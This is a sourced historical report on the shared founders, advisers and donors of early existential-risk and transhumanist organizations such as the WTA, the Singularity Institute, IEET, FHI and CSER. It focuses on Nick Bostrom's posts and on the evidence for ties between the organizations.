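# Overlapping founders, advisors and donors across early existential-risk organizations

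## What were these organizations, and where did their founders meet?

An existential risk is a threat of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Between 2000 and 2013, a few small organizations in the United States and Britain began to study such threats. They included the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013; the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford; the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a US think tank; and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Many of the same people founded, advised, staffed and funded these organizations, and several of them had known one another since the 1990s, largely through email.

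The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the concept of existential risk in a 2002 article. Under his definition, a permanent worldwide tyranny would count even if it killed nobody. Global catastrophic risk is a wider category that covers any threat of serious harm on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity would recover. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be a global catastrophe, but it would be an existential one only if the survivors could never rebuild.

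Bostrom's article appeared in the journal of the World Transhumanist Association (WTA), which he had co-founded four years earlier. Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to extend their lives and abilities far beyond present limits. In *Transhumanist Declaration*, a message to fellow enthusiasts, Bostrom (1998) gave the version he had been using in conversation: "we can and should use technology to overcome our biological limitations". The worry about extinction grew fairly directly out of this hope, since anyone who expects an enormous future has more to lose. According to *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025), Bostrom was writing as early as 2001 that nanotechnology and machine intelligence could interfere with humanity's ascent to a transhuman future.

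### The organizations

The WTA is the oldest of the main group. Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded it in early 1998. That February, in *Announcement* (Bostrom, 1998), Bostrom sent out its first mission statement, which included the aim of "turning transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline". For three years the WTA was a loose collection of web pages, documents and online discussion. After a 2001 meeting with Bostrom and the philosopher Mark Walker, James Hughes, a sociologist at Trinity College in Connecticut, became its secretary, and the association adopted a constitution and incorporated as a nonprofit. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) put its membership at about 3,000 people in more than 100 countries, with volunteers doing all the work. It later took the name Humanity+.

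The Singularity Institute began as a project to build a machine more intelligent than any person. Its name refers to a prediction that the statistician I. J. Good first stated clearly in 1965. He argued that such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Brian Atkins, Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on artificial intelligence who was then 20, founded the institute on 27 July 2000, the date given in Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The institute, a US nonprofit, began accepting donations in April 2001, once it had tax-exempt status. It was tiny, and Yudkowsky was still writing about the need for an executive director in April 2003. The institute announced one, Tyler Emerson, in March 2004.

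The institute gave its purpose on its tax return as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" is capitalized because it is a technical term. According to its abstract, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) is about how to design a "Friendly", or benevolent, AI. Even a curt program would be Friendly in this sense if it reliably did good.

Bostrom and Hughes set up IEET in 2004 as a US nonprofit think tank. In his 2005 history of the transhumanist movement, Bostrom wrote that IEET's purpose was to "promote the ethical use of technology to expand human capacities". It has had a very small staff and a larger group of appointed fellows, not all of whom call themselves transhumanists.

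FHI followed in 2005, with Bostrom as director. It was part of Oxford University, within the Faculty of Philosophy and what was then the James Martin 21st Century School, and was never a separate legal entity. Its funding was a small part of a very large gift to Oxford from James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur who had turned to writing about the future. Ough describes this share as enough for a few people for three years, and Bostrom used it to hire three researchers. They were to study the "big-picture questions" about humanity's prospects. In its first years, the institute worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, and also on catastrophes. Oxford closed it in April 2024.

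CSER came last, in 2012. Its founders were the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped build Skype. Like FHI, it is a university research centre, and it started very small. Its stated purpose was to study risks that could end human life, especially those from new technology.

The engineer Eric Drexler and his then wife, Christine Peterson, founded the Foresight Institute in California in 1986 to prepare the world for nanotechnology, by which Drexler meant machines that build things molecule by molecule. Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder started the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in 2002 to focus more narrowly on the dangers of the same technology. Eric Klien's Lifeboat Foundation, a Nevada nonprofit, concentrated on assembling very large advisory boards. Two risk researchers, Seth Baum and Tony Barrett, founded the Global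 Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank without a campus, in 2011.

### The Extropians list

The most important meeting place was the Extropy Institute's email list. Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the institute in 1992. They coined "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. They were optimistic about technology and, at first, had a clear libertarian streak. The institute also held conferences, but Bostrom thought the mailing list mattered more, and wrote that many people first encountered transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s.

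Bostrom names Anders Sandberg and Robin Hanson among the list's "more thoughtful regulars". Sandberg was a Swedish neuroscience student who later became one of FHI's first researchers. Hanson became an economist at George Mason University and started the blog Overcoming Bias in 2006. Ough also places Bostrom, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Drexler on the list. *A double feature on the extropians*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hanson and Drexler among the list's prominent members.

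Much of the list's traffic survives, so the evidence for most of these people is better than later recollection. Yudkowsky was posting there by November 1996, at age 17. Bostrom used the list in February 1998 to announce the WTA and ask for volunteers to build its web pages. That same year, Hanson organized a debate on the version of the Singularity that the novelist Vernor Vinge had popularized in 1993. Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* records how the debate was arranged. The invitation list had 34 names, including Bostrom, Drexler, Sandberg and Yudkowsky. Thirteen people wrote comments, Vinge answered them, and from 6 to 20 September the debate moved to the Extropians list, where anyone could join in.

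An invitation shows only that Hanson thought a person worth asking. He also invited Freeman Dyson, Marvin Minsky and Good himself, and nobody would infer that Dyson belonged to a circle of transhumanists. Drexler is the weakest case of the five. He was already famous for his 1986 book on nanotechnology, so Hanson could have invited him without knowing him from the list, and the evidence for his membership is what later writers report.

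The exchange between Bostrom and Yudkowsky in December 1998 is much stronger evidence, because the two men were plainly arguing with each other about the question that later occupied both their institutes. In a message headed *Re: Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?*, Bostrom suggested that the Singularity might be worth postponing. He argued that waiting a year was right if it would greatly raise the chance that people then alive survived the Singularity. Yudkowsky (1998) saw no need for such planning, because he thought that if sparing the living was the moral course, superintelligent beings would follow the same reasoning and act on it. Bostrom was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral", and pointed out that some very intelligent humans are also very wicked.

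Yudkowsky then pressed Bostrom on an apparent contradiction, asking why anyone should build a moral system into a mind intelligent enough to recognize good and bad. Bostrom (1998) replied that a superintelligence could certainly work out what people mean by "good", but its designers would still have to give it the values to act on, because knowing what is right is separate from wanting to do it. He also said that he hoped to write a paper over Christmas on how to control a superintelligence. The Singularity Institute was founded 19 months after this exchange, and FHI almost seven years after it.

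The WTA was both a product of this milieu and partly a reaction to it. Bostrom wrote that the founders wanted a form of transhumanism that was open to people of any politics and free of the "cultishness" that critics had seen in some earlier gatherings. The break was friendly. Bostrom credits More and Sandberg, along with Pearce, with major contributions to the WTA's main explanatory document, the *Transhumanist FAQ*, and more than fifty people commented on drafts. So Bostrom and Sandberg had already written something together by 1998, seven years before Bostrom chose Sandberg for FHI.

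### Foresight, SL4 and TransVision

Founders could meet in person at Foresight's gatherings. *WTA Update 2*, Bostrom and Pearce's second newsletter for WTA members, called for more contact with "related professional organizations such as the Foresight Institute" and asked members who already had contacts there to use them. In May 2000, Yudkowsky hurried out a new version of his design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, in time for that year's Foresight Gathering. He and the Atkinses founded the Singularity Institute ten weeks later. The timing is suggestive, but it does not establish that the three made their plans at the event.

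By then Yudkowsky's circle also had its own mailing list, SL4, which carried its first message on 6 February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale for ranking ideas about the future by how startling people find them. The list covered transhumanism, superintelligent AI and existential risks, so the term "existential risk" was in use on an AI enthusiasts' list early in the decade. The Singularity Institute also used SL4 for announcements. Yudkowsky announced a draft of his paper "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" there in April 2002, and a year later he posted that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers".

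TransVision, the WTA's annual conference, provides the first dated link between two of the organizations themselves. Timelines lists the Singularity Institute as a sponsor of TransVision 2004, held from 5 to 8 August, and of TransVision 2005, held in Caracas from 22 to 24 July. The first sponsorship came within five months of Emerson's appointment and Michael Anissimov's arrival as advocacy director, so it looks like part of a general push for attention that the institute finally had the staff to make. In 2005 the institute also gave talks at Stanford, at a life-extension conference and at the Terasem Foundation. The sponsorships show that the institute wanted to reach transhumanists and that the WTA was happy to have it as a sponsor, but they are not evidence that either organization had a say in the other's decisions.

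### The Singularity Institute's change of aim

Yudkowsky's change of mind explains why an institute for building superhuman AI belonged to a network devoted to preventing catastrophe. The surviving messages show most of that change.

In 1996 Yudkowsky wanted to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. His *Interim purpose* (1996), posted to the Extropians list that November, reproduces an argument with a correspondent, Tim Freeman. Freeman thought the goal should be to reach the Singularity with the highest possible probability, even if that took longer. Yudkowsky answered that the fastest path was also the most probable one, because civilization might not have long: "How long do you think things are going to last?" He also said that the superintelligent "Powers" that would exist after the Singularity would be ethical, and that he was "more certain of that than I am of the sun rising tomorrow".

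Yudkowsky's later essay *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* describes and criticizes his 1997 argument, which was the reasoning behind this confidence. He had argued roughly that life either has a meaning or has none. If it has none, every outcome has a value of zero, so that possibility doesn't affect any choice, and one may as well act as if life has meaning. Humans have failed for thousands of years to discover that meaning, but a superintelligence could, so building one is the right thing to do. If anyone objected that the machine might wipe out humanity, he could reply that either this was in fact right, or nothing was right and the objection had no force.

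Yudkowsky later found many errors in this reasoning. The main one was treating "should" as a kind of force that compels any mind that works it out, an assumption Bostrom had questioned in 1998. The essay also shows that concern for human survival was part of his thinking from the start. He was in a hurry to reach superintelligence because he feared that weapons based on nanotechnology would arrive first, and he expected AI to save humanity from them.

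Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) set out the steps needed to reach the Singularity and proposed creating an institution to carry them out. Once the Singularity Institute existed, he marked much of the plan obsolete, including its idea of starting an AI industry. The institute added safety to its programme in 2001 with *Creating Friendly AI*, but it did not slow down. In July, a month after finishing that work, it launched Flare, a programming language meant to help build a superhuman AI.

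*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) places the decisive turn in late 2002. Yudkowsky looked back at his 1997 proposals, saw what they would have done if anyone had carried them out, and concluded that the only responsible thing to say was "I'm not ready". Until then he had accepted that an AI had to be Friendly without really believing that he could fail to make it so. Afterwards he held that nobody should start building an AI until they knew positively that doing so was safe. The institute cancelled Flare in 2003.

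His account is a memoir written six years after the event, and he admits in the companion essay that he does not trust his memory of those years. The messages of 1996 and 1998 show that he did hold the views he later disowned, but it is harder to date when he gave them up. Through 2006, the institute's tax returns listed the same purpose, to create a Friendly, self-improving AI. The institute changed the wording in 2007 to put more weight on safety and on fostering a research community. It did not add the aim to "improve the probability of humanity surviving future technological advances" until 2010, some eight years after its founder changed his views. That lag is consistent with his account, since he had changed his mind about when to build AI but still meant to build it.

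Yudkowsky attributes the change to a new understanding of optimization, the process by which a mind steers the world towards a goal, and does not mention Bostrom when he tells the story. Bostrom had made the crucial objection on the list four years earlier, so he could have persuaded Yudkowsky, but nothing in the record shows that the objection moved Yudkowsky at the time.

Some of Yudkowsky's peers thought the new policy was a mistake. Shane Legg, who would co-found the AI company DeepMind in 2010, argued in the comments under the 2008 post that the first powerful AI would be the one that mattered, whoever built it, and that a small group attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer permitted methods was unlikely to finish first. Yudkowsky replied that making an AI Friendly meant designing the whole system that way, and that Friendliness could not be added to someone else's machine.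 Once he regarded a badly designed AI as a likely cause of human extinction, he and Bostrom were working on the same problem. By 2005 he was writing chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited.

### Two kinds of tie, and the records behind them

Reading the same mailing list makes people acquaintances, which is a weak basis for claims about organizations. This report distinguishes two stronger kinds of connection. A working tie runs through a founder, director, officer, employee or substantial donor, someone who made decisions, did the work or paid for it. An advisory tie runs through someone on a published list of advisers, who may have done a lot, a little or nothing. When one person holds posts in two organizations at once, the connection is called an interlock, and the tie at each end can be working or advisory. Bostrom co-founded both the WTA and IEET, so he had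 a working tie to each.

Peter Thiel, the technology investor, shows why it matters to distinguish advisory ties from working ties. He joined the Singularity Institute's board of advisors on 13 February 2006, which alone would be only an advisory tie because it doesn't show what he did. But he was also matching other people's donations to the institute, up to $100,000, in a fundraiser that ended six days later, so his was a working tie. Many members of such boards have no similar record of involvement.

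US charities file an annual return, Form 990, that names their officers and directors and reports their income. It is the most dependable record of who worked with which organization, but it does not cover advisory boards, and its statement of purpose may be years out of date, as the Singularity Institute's was. FHI and CSER did not file their own returns because they were parts of universities.

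Archived web pages fill some of the gap. The earliest surviving copy of the Singularity Institute's website dates from 14 September 2000, seven weeks after the founding. A copy of a staff page shows who was listed that day but not when they started, and names often stay up long after people leave. Dates in email archives can also be unreliable. One folder in the archive of the *Extropians* list holds 1,633 messages dated from July 1996 to February 2036, presumably because somebody's computer clock was wrong.

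Organizations and their communities also write their own histories, which are convenient and sometimes careless. *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a profile on LessWrong, the community site Yudkowsky started, gives 2001 as the year he co-founded the institute. It was founded in July 2000, and the later year may reflect when donations became possible.

Memory is often the only record of how people met, and it is the least reliable kind. In Ough's account of FHI's origin, Bostrom captivated Martin over dinner at Oxford. Ough adds that Bostrom can no longer recall which dinner happened when and that Martin, who died in 2013, cannot be asked, so the anecdote is second-hand. Bostrom says there was no single turning point.

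The written histories of transhumanism come from people close to it. Bostrom's *A history of transhumanist thought* (2005), the fullest account by a participant, describes two organizations he had co-founded, and Oxford's catalogue lists one of them, IEET, as the publisher. Elise Bohan's *A history of transhumanism* (2018), a doctoral thesis at Macquarie University in Sydney, was the first book-length history of the subject and the work of a trained historian. In its abstract, she urges readers to take transhumanist ideas "very seriously", and she later became a senior research scholar at FHI, according to Griffith Review's *Elise Bohan*. These ties don't make either history wrong, but where a recollection conflicts with a dated message or a tax return, the document is better evidence.

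## Which posts did Nick Bostrom hold, and how active was he in each?

Nick Bostrom was involved with nearly every organization in this history, but the extent of his involvement varied widely. He founded or ran the WTA, its journal, IEET, FHI and a smaller Oxford programme. He advised the Singularity Institute and, by most accounts, CSER and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark and others started in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Many of these posts followed one another, so a list without dates greatly overstates how busy he was at any one time.

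Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* is the fullest record of his career. It is good evidence for his university jobs, since Oxford or Yale could easily contradict a false claim, but it is patchy on everything else. It lists no advisory seats and no post at IEET, which he certainly co-founded, so an organization's absence from the CV is little evidence that he wasn't involved.

### The transhumanist bodies

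Bostrom was a doctoral student at the London School of Economics when he and David Pearce started the WTA. His CV lists this under "professional service", alongside refereeing for journals, and dates it to 1997. But his announcement is from February 1998, and a BenBella Books biography written while he was teaching at Yale also gives 1998. The announcement is the better evidence. Perhaps he and Pearce began planning the year before.

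He was active in the association for years. He drafted its founding texts. While he was at Yale, from 2000 to 2002, he was also a "frequent spokesperson and commentator in the media", according to the BenBella account. The WTA published version 2.1 of his *Transhumanist FAQ* in 2003 or 2004 (he gives both years). In 2004 he raised $10,000 for the WTA from a private donor, a useful sum for an association of volunteers. This fundraising is the last dated work for the WTA in his CV.

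He says he was editor-in-chief of the association's journal from 1997 to 1998. The journal began as the *Journal of Transhumanism* and later became the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, the name he uses. No other evidence shows how much editing he did. His best-known early papers appeared there, including the 2002 article on existential risk and the 2005 history of transhumanism. He had helped to start the journal, but by his own dates he had stopped editing it about four years before the 2002 article.

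Bostrom's role at IEET is the hardest to establish. *Nick Bostrom*, an author note from the publisher Urbanomic, names him and James Hughes as the co-founders. A biography on Edge, a website of essays by scientists and other thinkers, describes the institute as "a kind of virtual think tank". Accounts of IEET usually also call Bostrom its chair, but his CV mentions the institute only in the title of a 2009 book. It is unknown whether he raised money, chose fellows or ran meetings after the founding.

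He has since left both organizations, but none of these biographies dates either departure. The Edge page could also mislead a reader about when he was active. According to the page, the WTA "now has some 4,400 members", and Bostrom is the author of *Superintelligence*, which came out in 2014. He had put the membership at about 3,000 in 2005, so the sentence about members must be later, but the association had renamed itself Humanity+ well before 2014. Somebody evidently added the new book to an old biography, and a reader who took the page at face value would think Bostrom was still promoting the WTA about ten years after his last recorded work for it.

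A profile on the Future of Life Institute's website, also written after *Superintelligence*, mentions only his Oxford posts. He may have left the transhumanist organizations by then, or the profile may just be too short to mention them. The two nonprofits' tax returns name their directors each year, so they are the most likely place to find the answer.

Bostrom did most of his transhumanist work before FHI opened. He was active in the WTA from 1998 until at least 2004, co-founded IEET in 2004, and became FHI's director in 2005. Some overlap is likely, since IEET was only about a year old when FHI opened, but we would need a dated list of directors to establish that he was helping to run all three in any one year.

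### The Oxford posts

Bostrom came to Oxford in 2003 as a British Academy postdoctoral fellow and directed FHI throughout its existence, from 2005 to 2024. He was clearly active in this role. He made the case for the institute to Oxford's development office, hoping for a share of James Martin's gift, and he named it and recruited its staff. His CV lists about twenty sums he obtained for FHI, from £5,500 in small private donations to a grant of £13.2 million. From 2006 to 2012 he also held a weekly research seminar with Julian Savulescu, the Oxford philosopher who had told him about Martin's plans.

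Anders Sandberg, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) from January 2006 until the end, warns readers that his history of it, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), is not unbiased. FHI's small early team produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, some of them on less important subjects because grants were available. Bostrom offered contracts of two or three years because Oxford made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, and FHI extended perhaps 30% of them. That gave him a good deal of power over who stayed at the field's best-known institute.

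Bostrom spent much less time on management. Tanya Singh, who held senior operations jobs at FHI for five years and was at times his assistant, told Ough in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that she had knocked on his office door only seven or eight times. In his August 2021 resignation letter, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who led FHI's programme for young researchers, praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of FHI's relations with the university.

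From 2011 to 2014 Bostrom had a second Oxford title, director of the Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology at the Oxford Martin School, for which he obtained £1.2 million. The programme produced its own research, including the widely cited estimate by two of its researchers, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, that automation might threaten 47% of jobs. But Sandberg describes the £1.2 million as a second round of Martin School funding for FHI, and the programme was so closely tied to the institute that its directorship hardly counts as a separate connection between organizations.

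### The advisory seats

An overview brochure from MIRI lists Bostrom as "research advisor" and mentions *Superintelligence*, so it dates from 2014 or later. It doesn't establish when he became an advisor, or whether he already was one when the organization was still the Singularity Institute. It is also unclear when he stopped, if he did. MIRI's *Our Team*, a later and undated page, lists four "spotlighted advisors", and he isn't one of them. "Spotlighted" suggests that there were other advisors, so he may still have been one.

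He clearly worked with the organization's people. He wrote a chapter on the ethics of AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and "Why We Need Friendly AI" with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute. After a conference in December 2012, staff of the two institutes discussed future plans over breakfast. None of this required an advisory title, so we can't tell what the title added.

The evidence for Bostrom's seat at CSER comes from other people's undated descriptions of him. The earliest sign of a connection is a comment on *New x-risk organization at Cambridge University*, the LessWrong post that announced the centre. The commenter was worried "to see that Nick Bostrom is involved in this group".

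It is hard to say what such a seat involved, because for several years CSER barely existed as a workplace. In April 2015, *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (Hebden, 2015) called it "a meeting of minds", with an on-the-ground research programme due to start that summer. An adviser to a centre like that might matter as much as anyone or hardly at all, depending on whether they turned up. Bostrom did so at least once, in September 2014, when he was in Berlin with people from both institutes, including CSER's co-founder Huw Price, after a biosecurity workshop at the German foreign ministry.

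Bostrom's seat at FLI is the least certain of his posts. FLI's profile of him lists his Oxford titles but gives no role at FLI and no dates. He was not on the board when FLI's *Our people* listed its five directors, who included Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn. FHI took part in the conferences that FLI held in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar in 2017, and FHI researchers received $1.8 million in FLI's first round of grants. There is no evidence either way on whether Bostrom, if he was an adviser at the time, had any say in those grants.

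| Organization | Post | Years | Evidence of activity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTA | Co-founder | 1998 to at least 2004 | Wrote founding texts, spoke to the press, raised $10,000 | Bostrom; BenBella Books |
| *Journal of Evolution and Technology* | Editor-in-chief | 1997–1998 | His own CV only | Bostrom |
| IEET | Co-founder; chair by most accounts | From 2004, end unknown | Founding only | Urbanomic; Edge |
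| FHI | Director | 2005–2024 | Hired staff, raised money, led research | Sandberg; Ough |
| Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology | Director | 2011–2014 | Raised £1.2 million | Bostrom; Sandberg |
| Singularity Institute (later MIRI) | Research adviser | Listed in 2014 or later; start and end unknown | Wrote with its staff | MIRI; Bostrom |
| CSER | Adviser, by most accounts | Unknown | Joined its people in Berlin, 2014 | Sandberg |
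| FLI | Adviser, by most accounts | Unknown | None of his own; FHI attended its conferences | Sandberg |

### Why the same philosopher?

Bostrom could move between these groups partly because of his education. He had studied philosophy, physics, mathematical logic, artificial intelligence and computational neuroscience, so he could follow an argument about AI design and then defend it in a philosophy journal. Of the many people on the Extropians list who had thought hard about superintelligence, he was one of very few who had also taught philosophy at Yale and won a fellowship at Oxford.

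That made him useful to each group for a different reason. The transhumanists needed a spokesman whom journalists and academics would take seriously. The Singularity Institute had no university backing, and its founder, Yudkowsky, was self-taught. Ough treats Yudkowsky's joint work with Bostrom as the point when Yudkowsky's unorthodox ideas entered academia. When Cambridge wanted a centre for existential risk, Bostrom had already been running a similar one at Oxford for seven years.

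Bostrom also knew the founders before they started the organizations he advised. He had been arguing with Yudkowsky since 1998. In 2005 he and Tegmark published a short paper in *Nature* on the chance of a doomsday catastrophe, nine years before FLI began. His CV still lists Martin Rees, a co-founder of CSER, as a referee, and gives his title as president of the Royal Society. Rees left that office in 2010, so he was apparently willing to vouch for Bostrom at least two years before CSER existed.

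One could read this record as evidence that Bostrom directed a network. FHI was the hub of the field for much of this period. Yudkowsky spoke at its 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, and Hughes attended. CSER's founding executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, came from FHI, where he had been the administrator. The later organizations also took up the concept of existential risk, which Bostrom had defined.

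But there is very little sign that Bostrom directed other organizations, in the sense of controlling their appointments, money or decisions. Nothing shows that he placed Ó hÉigeartaigh at CSER. The one payment between these bodies that appears alongside an advisory seat went from FLI to Bostrom's own institute. Other people founded the Singularity Institute, CSER and FLI. Bostrom also left so much of FHI's management undone that it is hard to imagine him quietly managing three other organizations.

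The alternative is that the field was so small that every new group asked the same person. *Researchers in value alignment theory*, a list of AI alignment researchers by Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano (username paulfchristiano), last updated in February 2016, gives some idea of the field's size. ("Alignment" means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend.) Of the first eight people on the list, four were at MIRI, two at FHI and two at the University of California, Berkeley. This was two years after *Superintelligence*, when the subject was much better known than it had been in 2005.

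The list has an obvious weakness as evidence, because its editors included themselves and decided who else counted. A field can look small because few people work in it or because its members notice only one another. Anyone who wanted advice on pandemics or nuclear war could have found hundreds of specialists. But few people had thought about human extinction as a single subject, so a new organization that wanted advice on it had few candidates besides Bostrom.

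On the whole, the field's small size explains the advisory seats better. Bostrom directed one institute, helped found two associations, and gave his name and some of his time to other people's projects. He may still have influenced those projects a great deal through his writing, but he didn't need a post for that.

A small field has dangers even if nobody directs it. The commenter who worried about Bostrom's role at CSER thought highly of him, but objected that when the same few people advise every organization, the organizations may all fix on the same early ideas and on whichever dangers come most easily to mind. The commenter argued from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilizations in such a large universe. One possible answer is a "Great Filter", an obstacle that stops nearly all species before they spread through space. If the obstacle is still ahead of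 us, other species probably noticed the same puzzle and worried about extinction too, and it didn't save them. So the real danger may be one that intelligent people overlook even while searching for it, in which case many independent searchers would be better.

The argument is speculative because it assumes that other civilizations existed and reasoned roughly as we do. The simpler worry behind it, which doesn't depend on that assumption, is that agreement among four organizations counts for less than it seems to if they all consult the same philosopher.

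### The end of FHI

Shortly before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff. In 2020, according to Sandberg, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. Ough dates the hiring freeze to late in the year, and every former staff member he interviewed believed that such measures were meant to throttle the institute. The faculty sometimes allowed exceptions, but researchers left and FHI could seldom replace them. Its largest team, on AI governance, left the university in 2021 and became an independent organization. By June 2022, FHI was back to its 2017 size.

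FHI's staff blamed a slow and rigid bureaucracy. Even after the funder and the university had approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into FHI's account. The faculty, in turn, complained that FHI's people travelled without risk assessments, used Gmail instead of university email, and once left the faculty to pay the bills for a guest's SIM card that FHI had forgotten to cancel. These complaints are minor, but Ó hÉigeartaigh, who knew FHI from the inside, also wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The Global Priorities Institute, which worked on similarly large questions in a more conventional academic way, outlasted FHI in the same faculty, which makes it less likely that the faculty was simply hostile to the subject.

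Attempts at mediation and rescue failed. FHI asked its largest donor, Open Philanthropy, to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which annoyed the university, according to FHI staff. In 2023 Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated an offensive email he had written in 1996, and it cleared him that August. His senior colleagues considered hiring a chief executive, moving to the physics department or a college, and leaving Oxford altogether, but they were reluctant to give up the Oxford name. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

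Oxford's public statement gave no specific reason for closing FHI. Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI and, when he asked, said the email had played no part. Ough adds that Oxford has not contradicted this. The Center for Genetics and Society's *End of the Future of Humanity* called the closure good news and suggested instead that Oxford was trying to "slide away from two decades of association with this kind of thinking".

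The freeze began more than two years before the email became public in January 2023, so the email was probably not the original cause, though it could still have made FHI harder to save. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

Sandberg writes that FHI was partly to blame because it "did not invest enough in university politics and sociality" to form a stable relationship with its faculty. He adds that its people made serious missteps several times because they misjudged how others at Oxford would take what they said.

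## Who else served more than one organization?

Nick Bostrom was the best-connected person across these organizations, but at least ten others held posts in, or were at least listed by, two or more of them. Some had leadership roles, while others may have done little more than accept an invitation.

Scholars have studied interlocks mainly among large companies, where one person often sits on several boards. A shared director can carry information between firms, for instance by telling one board how another handled a takeover bid. A respected director can make a firm more credible to lenders and customers who know little about it. Shared directors can also help rivals coordinate, which is why US law has restricted competitors from sharing them since the Clayton Act of 1914.

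A shared seat doesn't show that organizations exchanged information, gained legitimacy or coordinated. Information moves only if the director turns up, knows something useful and passes it on. Legitimacy depends on outsiders noticing the name and caring about it, which they sometimes did. In 2006, *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a post on the longevity blog Fight Aging!, stressed the "cachet" of having Peter Thiel as the Singularity Institute's adviser and patron. Coordination means that at least one organization changed a decision. Agreement can also come before the shared seat, because organizations that already agree tend to invite the same people. Advisory seats probably have less effect than company board seats, because a company director has a vote and legal duties, while an adviser usually has neither.

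### Officers and directors

James Hughes is the clearest case of one person helping to run two organizations. Already the WTA's secretary, he served as its executive director from 2004 to 2006. He co-founded IEET in 2004, while he was running the WTA, so the two organizations almost certainly knew of each other's plans. By August 2007 he was IEET's executive director, according to *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* (Emerson, 2007), which announced the speakers for the Singularity Institute's annual conference.

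Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher with a software company called Novamente, became the Singularity Institute's director of research in 2007. Despite the title, he worked there only on projects related to OpenCog, an attempt to build general-purpose AI, according to Timelines. That work was hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's view that nobody should start building an AI before knowing it was safe. OpenCog began in 2008 with a grant from the institute and a large body of code and designs from Novamente, and Google paid for 11 interns that summer. So this overlap did move money and code, although one of the organizations was a business. Emerson left early in 2009, the institute lost interest in OpenCog, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010. The Lifeboat Foundation's web page *Dr. Ben Goertzel* still lists him as the institute's research director.

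Michael Vassar worked for more of these groups than Goertzel did. He was president of the Singularity Institute from February 2009 until 2012, when he left to start a medical advice company. Lifeboat Foundation's *Michael Vassar* describes his earlier work. The entry doesn't mention the presidency, so it probably dates from between mid-2007 and early 2009. He had raised a $200,000 challenge grant for the institute in the summer of 2007, belonged to a task force at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, and co-written a proposal for Lifeboat's programme on the dangers of nanotechnology. The entry adds that he supported the institute's main project, its plan for Friendly AI, but was "concerned about the realism of this approach".

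The evidence for Christine Peterson, a co-founder of Foresight, is thinner. She was its executive director in 1997, according to Tech Insider's *Biography*. *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, an announcement from April 2006, lists her and Eric Drexler as speakers at the Singularity Institute's first conference, and she was on the programme again in 2007. A Foresight Institute biography puts her on MIRI's advisory board. Because it uses the name MIRI, the wording dates from 2013 or later, but she may have joined earlier.

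Speaking at a conference is a weak tie. The 2007 programme's 17 speakers included Google's research director and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, but that doesn't make Google part of the network. Drexler, however, went on to work at FHI. A photograph in Sandberg's history shows him at an FHI seminar in May 2012, where he, Bostrom and the physicist David Deutsch discussed how to analyse the limits of technological progress. He later became a senior research fellow at the institute, which published his *Reframing Superintelligence* as a technical report in 2019.

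Anders Sandberg's early work on the WTA's *Transhumanist FAQ* was volunteer writing and not an office in the association.

### From Oxford to Cambridge

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's move from FHI to CSER is the best-documented link between any two of these organizations, because he described it publicly as it happened. A geneticist with a doctorate from Trinity College Dublin, he came to Oxford in September 2011 to manage the Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology. His CV describes his role at FHI from then on as that of a deputy director. By his own account, he increased FHI's staff from 5 to 16 and more than doubled its budget, and FHI was certainly growing at the time.

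CSER's launch in November 2012 attracted much notice, though it did not yet have premises or long-term funding. Huw Price then contacted FHI to suggest that the two institutes look for money together. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh's August 2013 account, *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, they applied to the European Research Council in January 2013 for a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk". Price, Martin Rees, Bostrom and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta were to lead it jointly. This was coordination in a fairly strict sense, since the two institutes might otherwise have competed for the same few funders. The bid also made Bostrom a prospective partner in CSER's research, a closer tie than an advisory seat.

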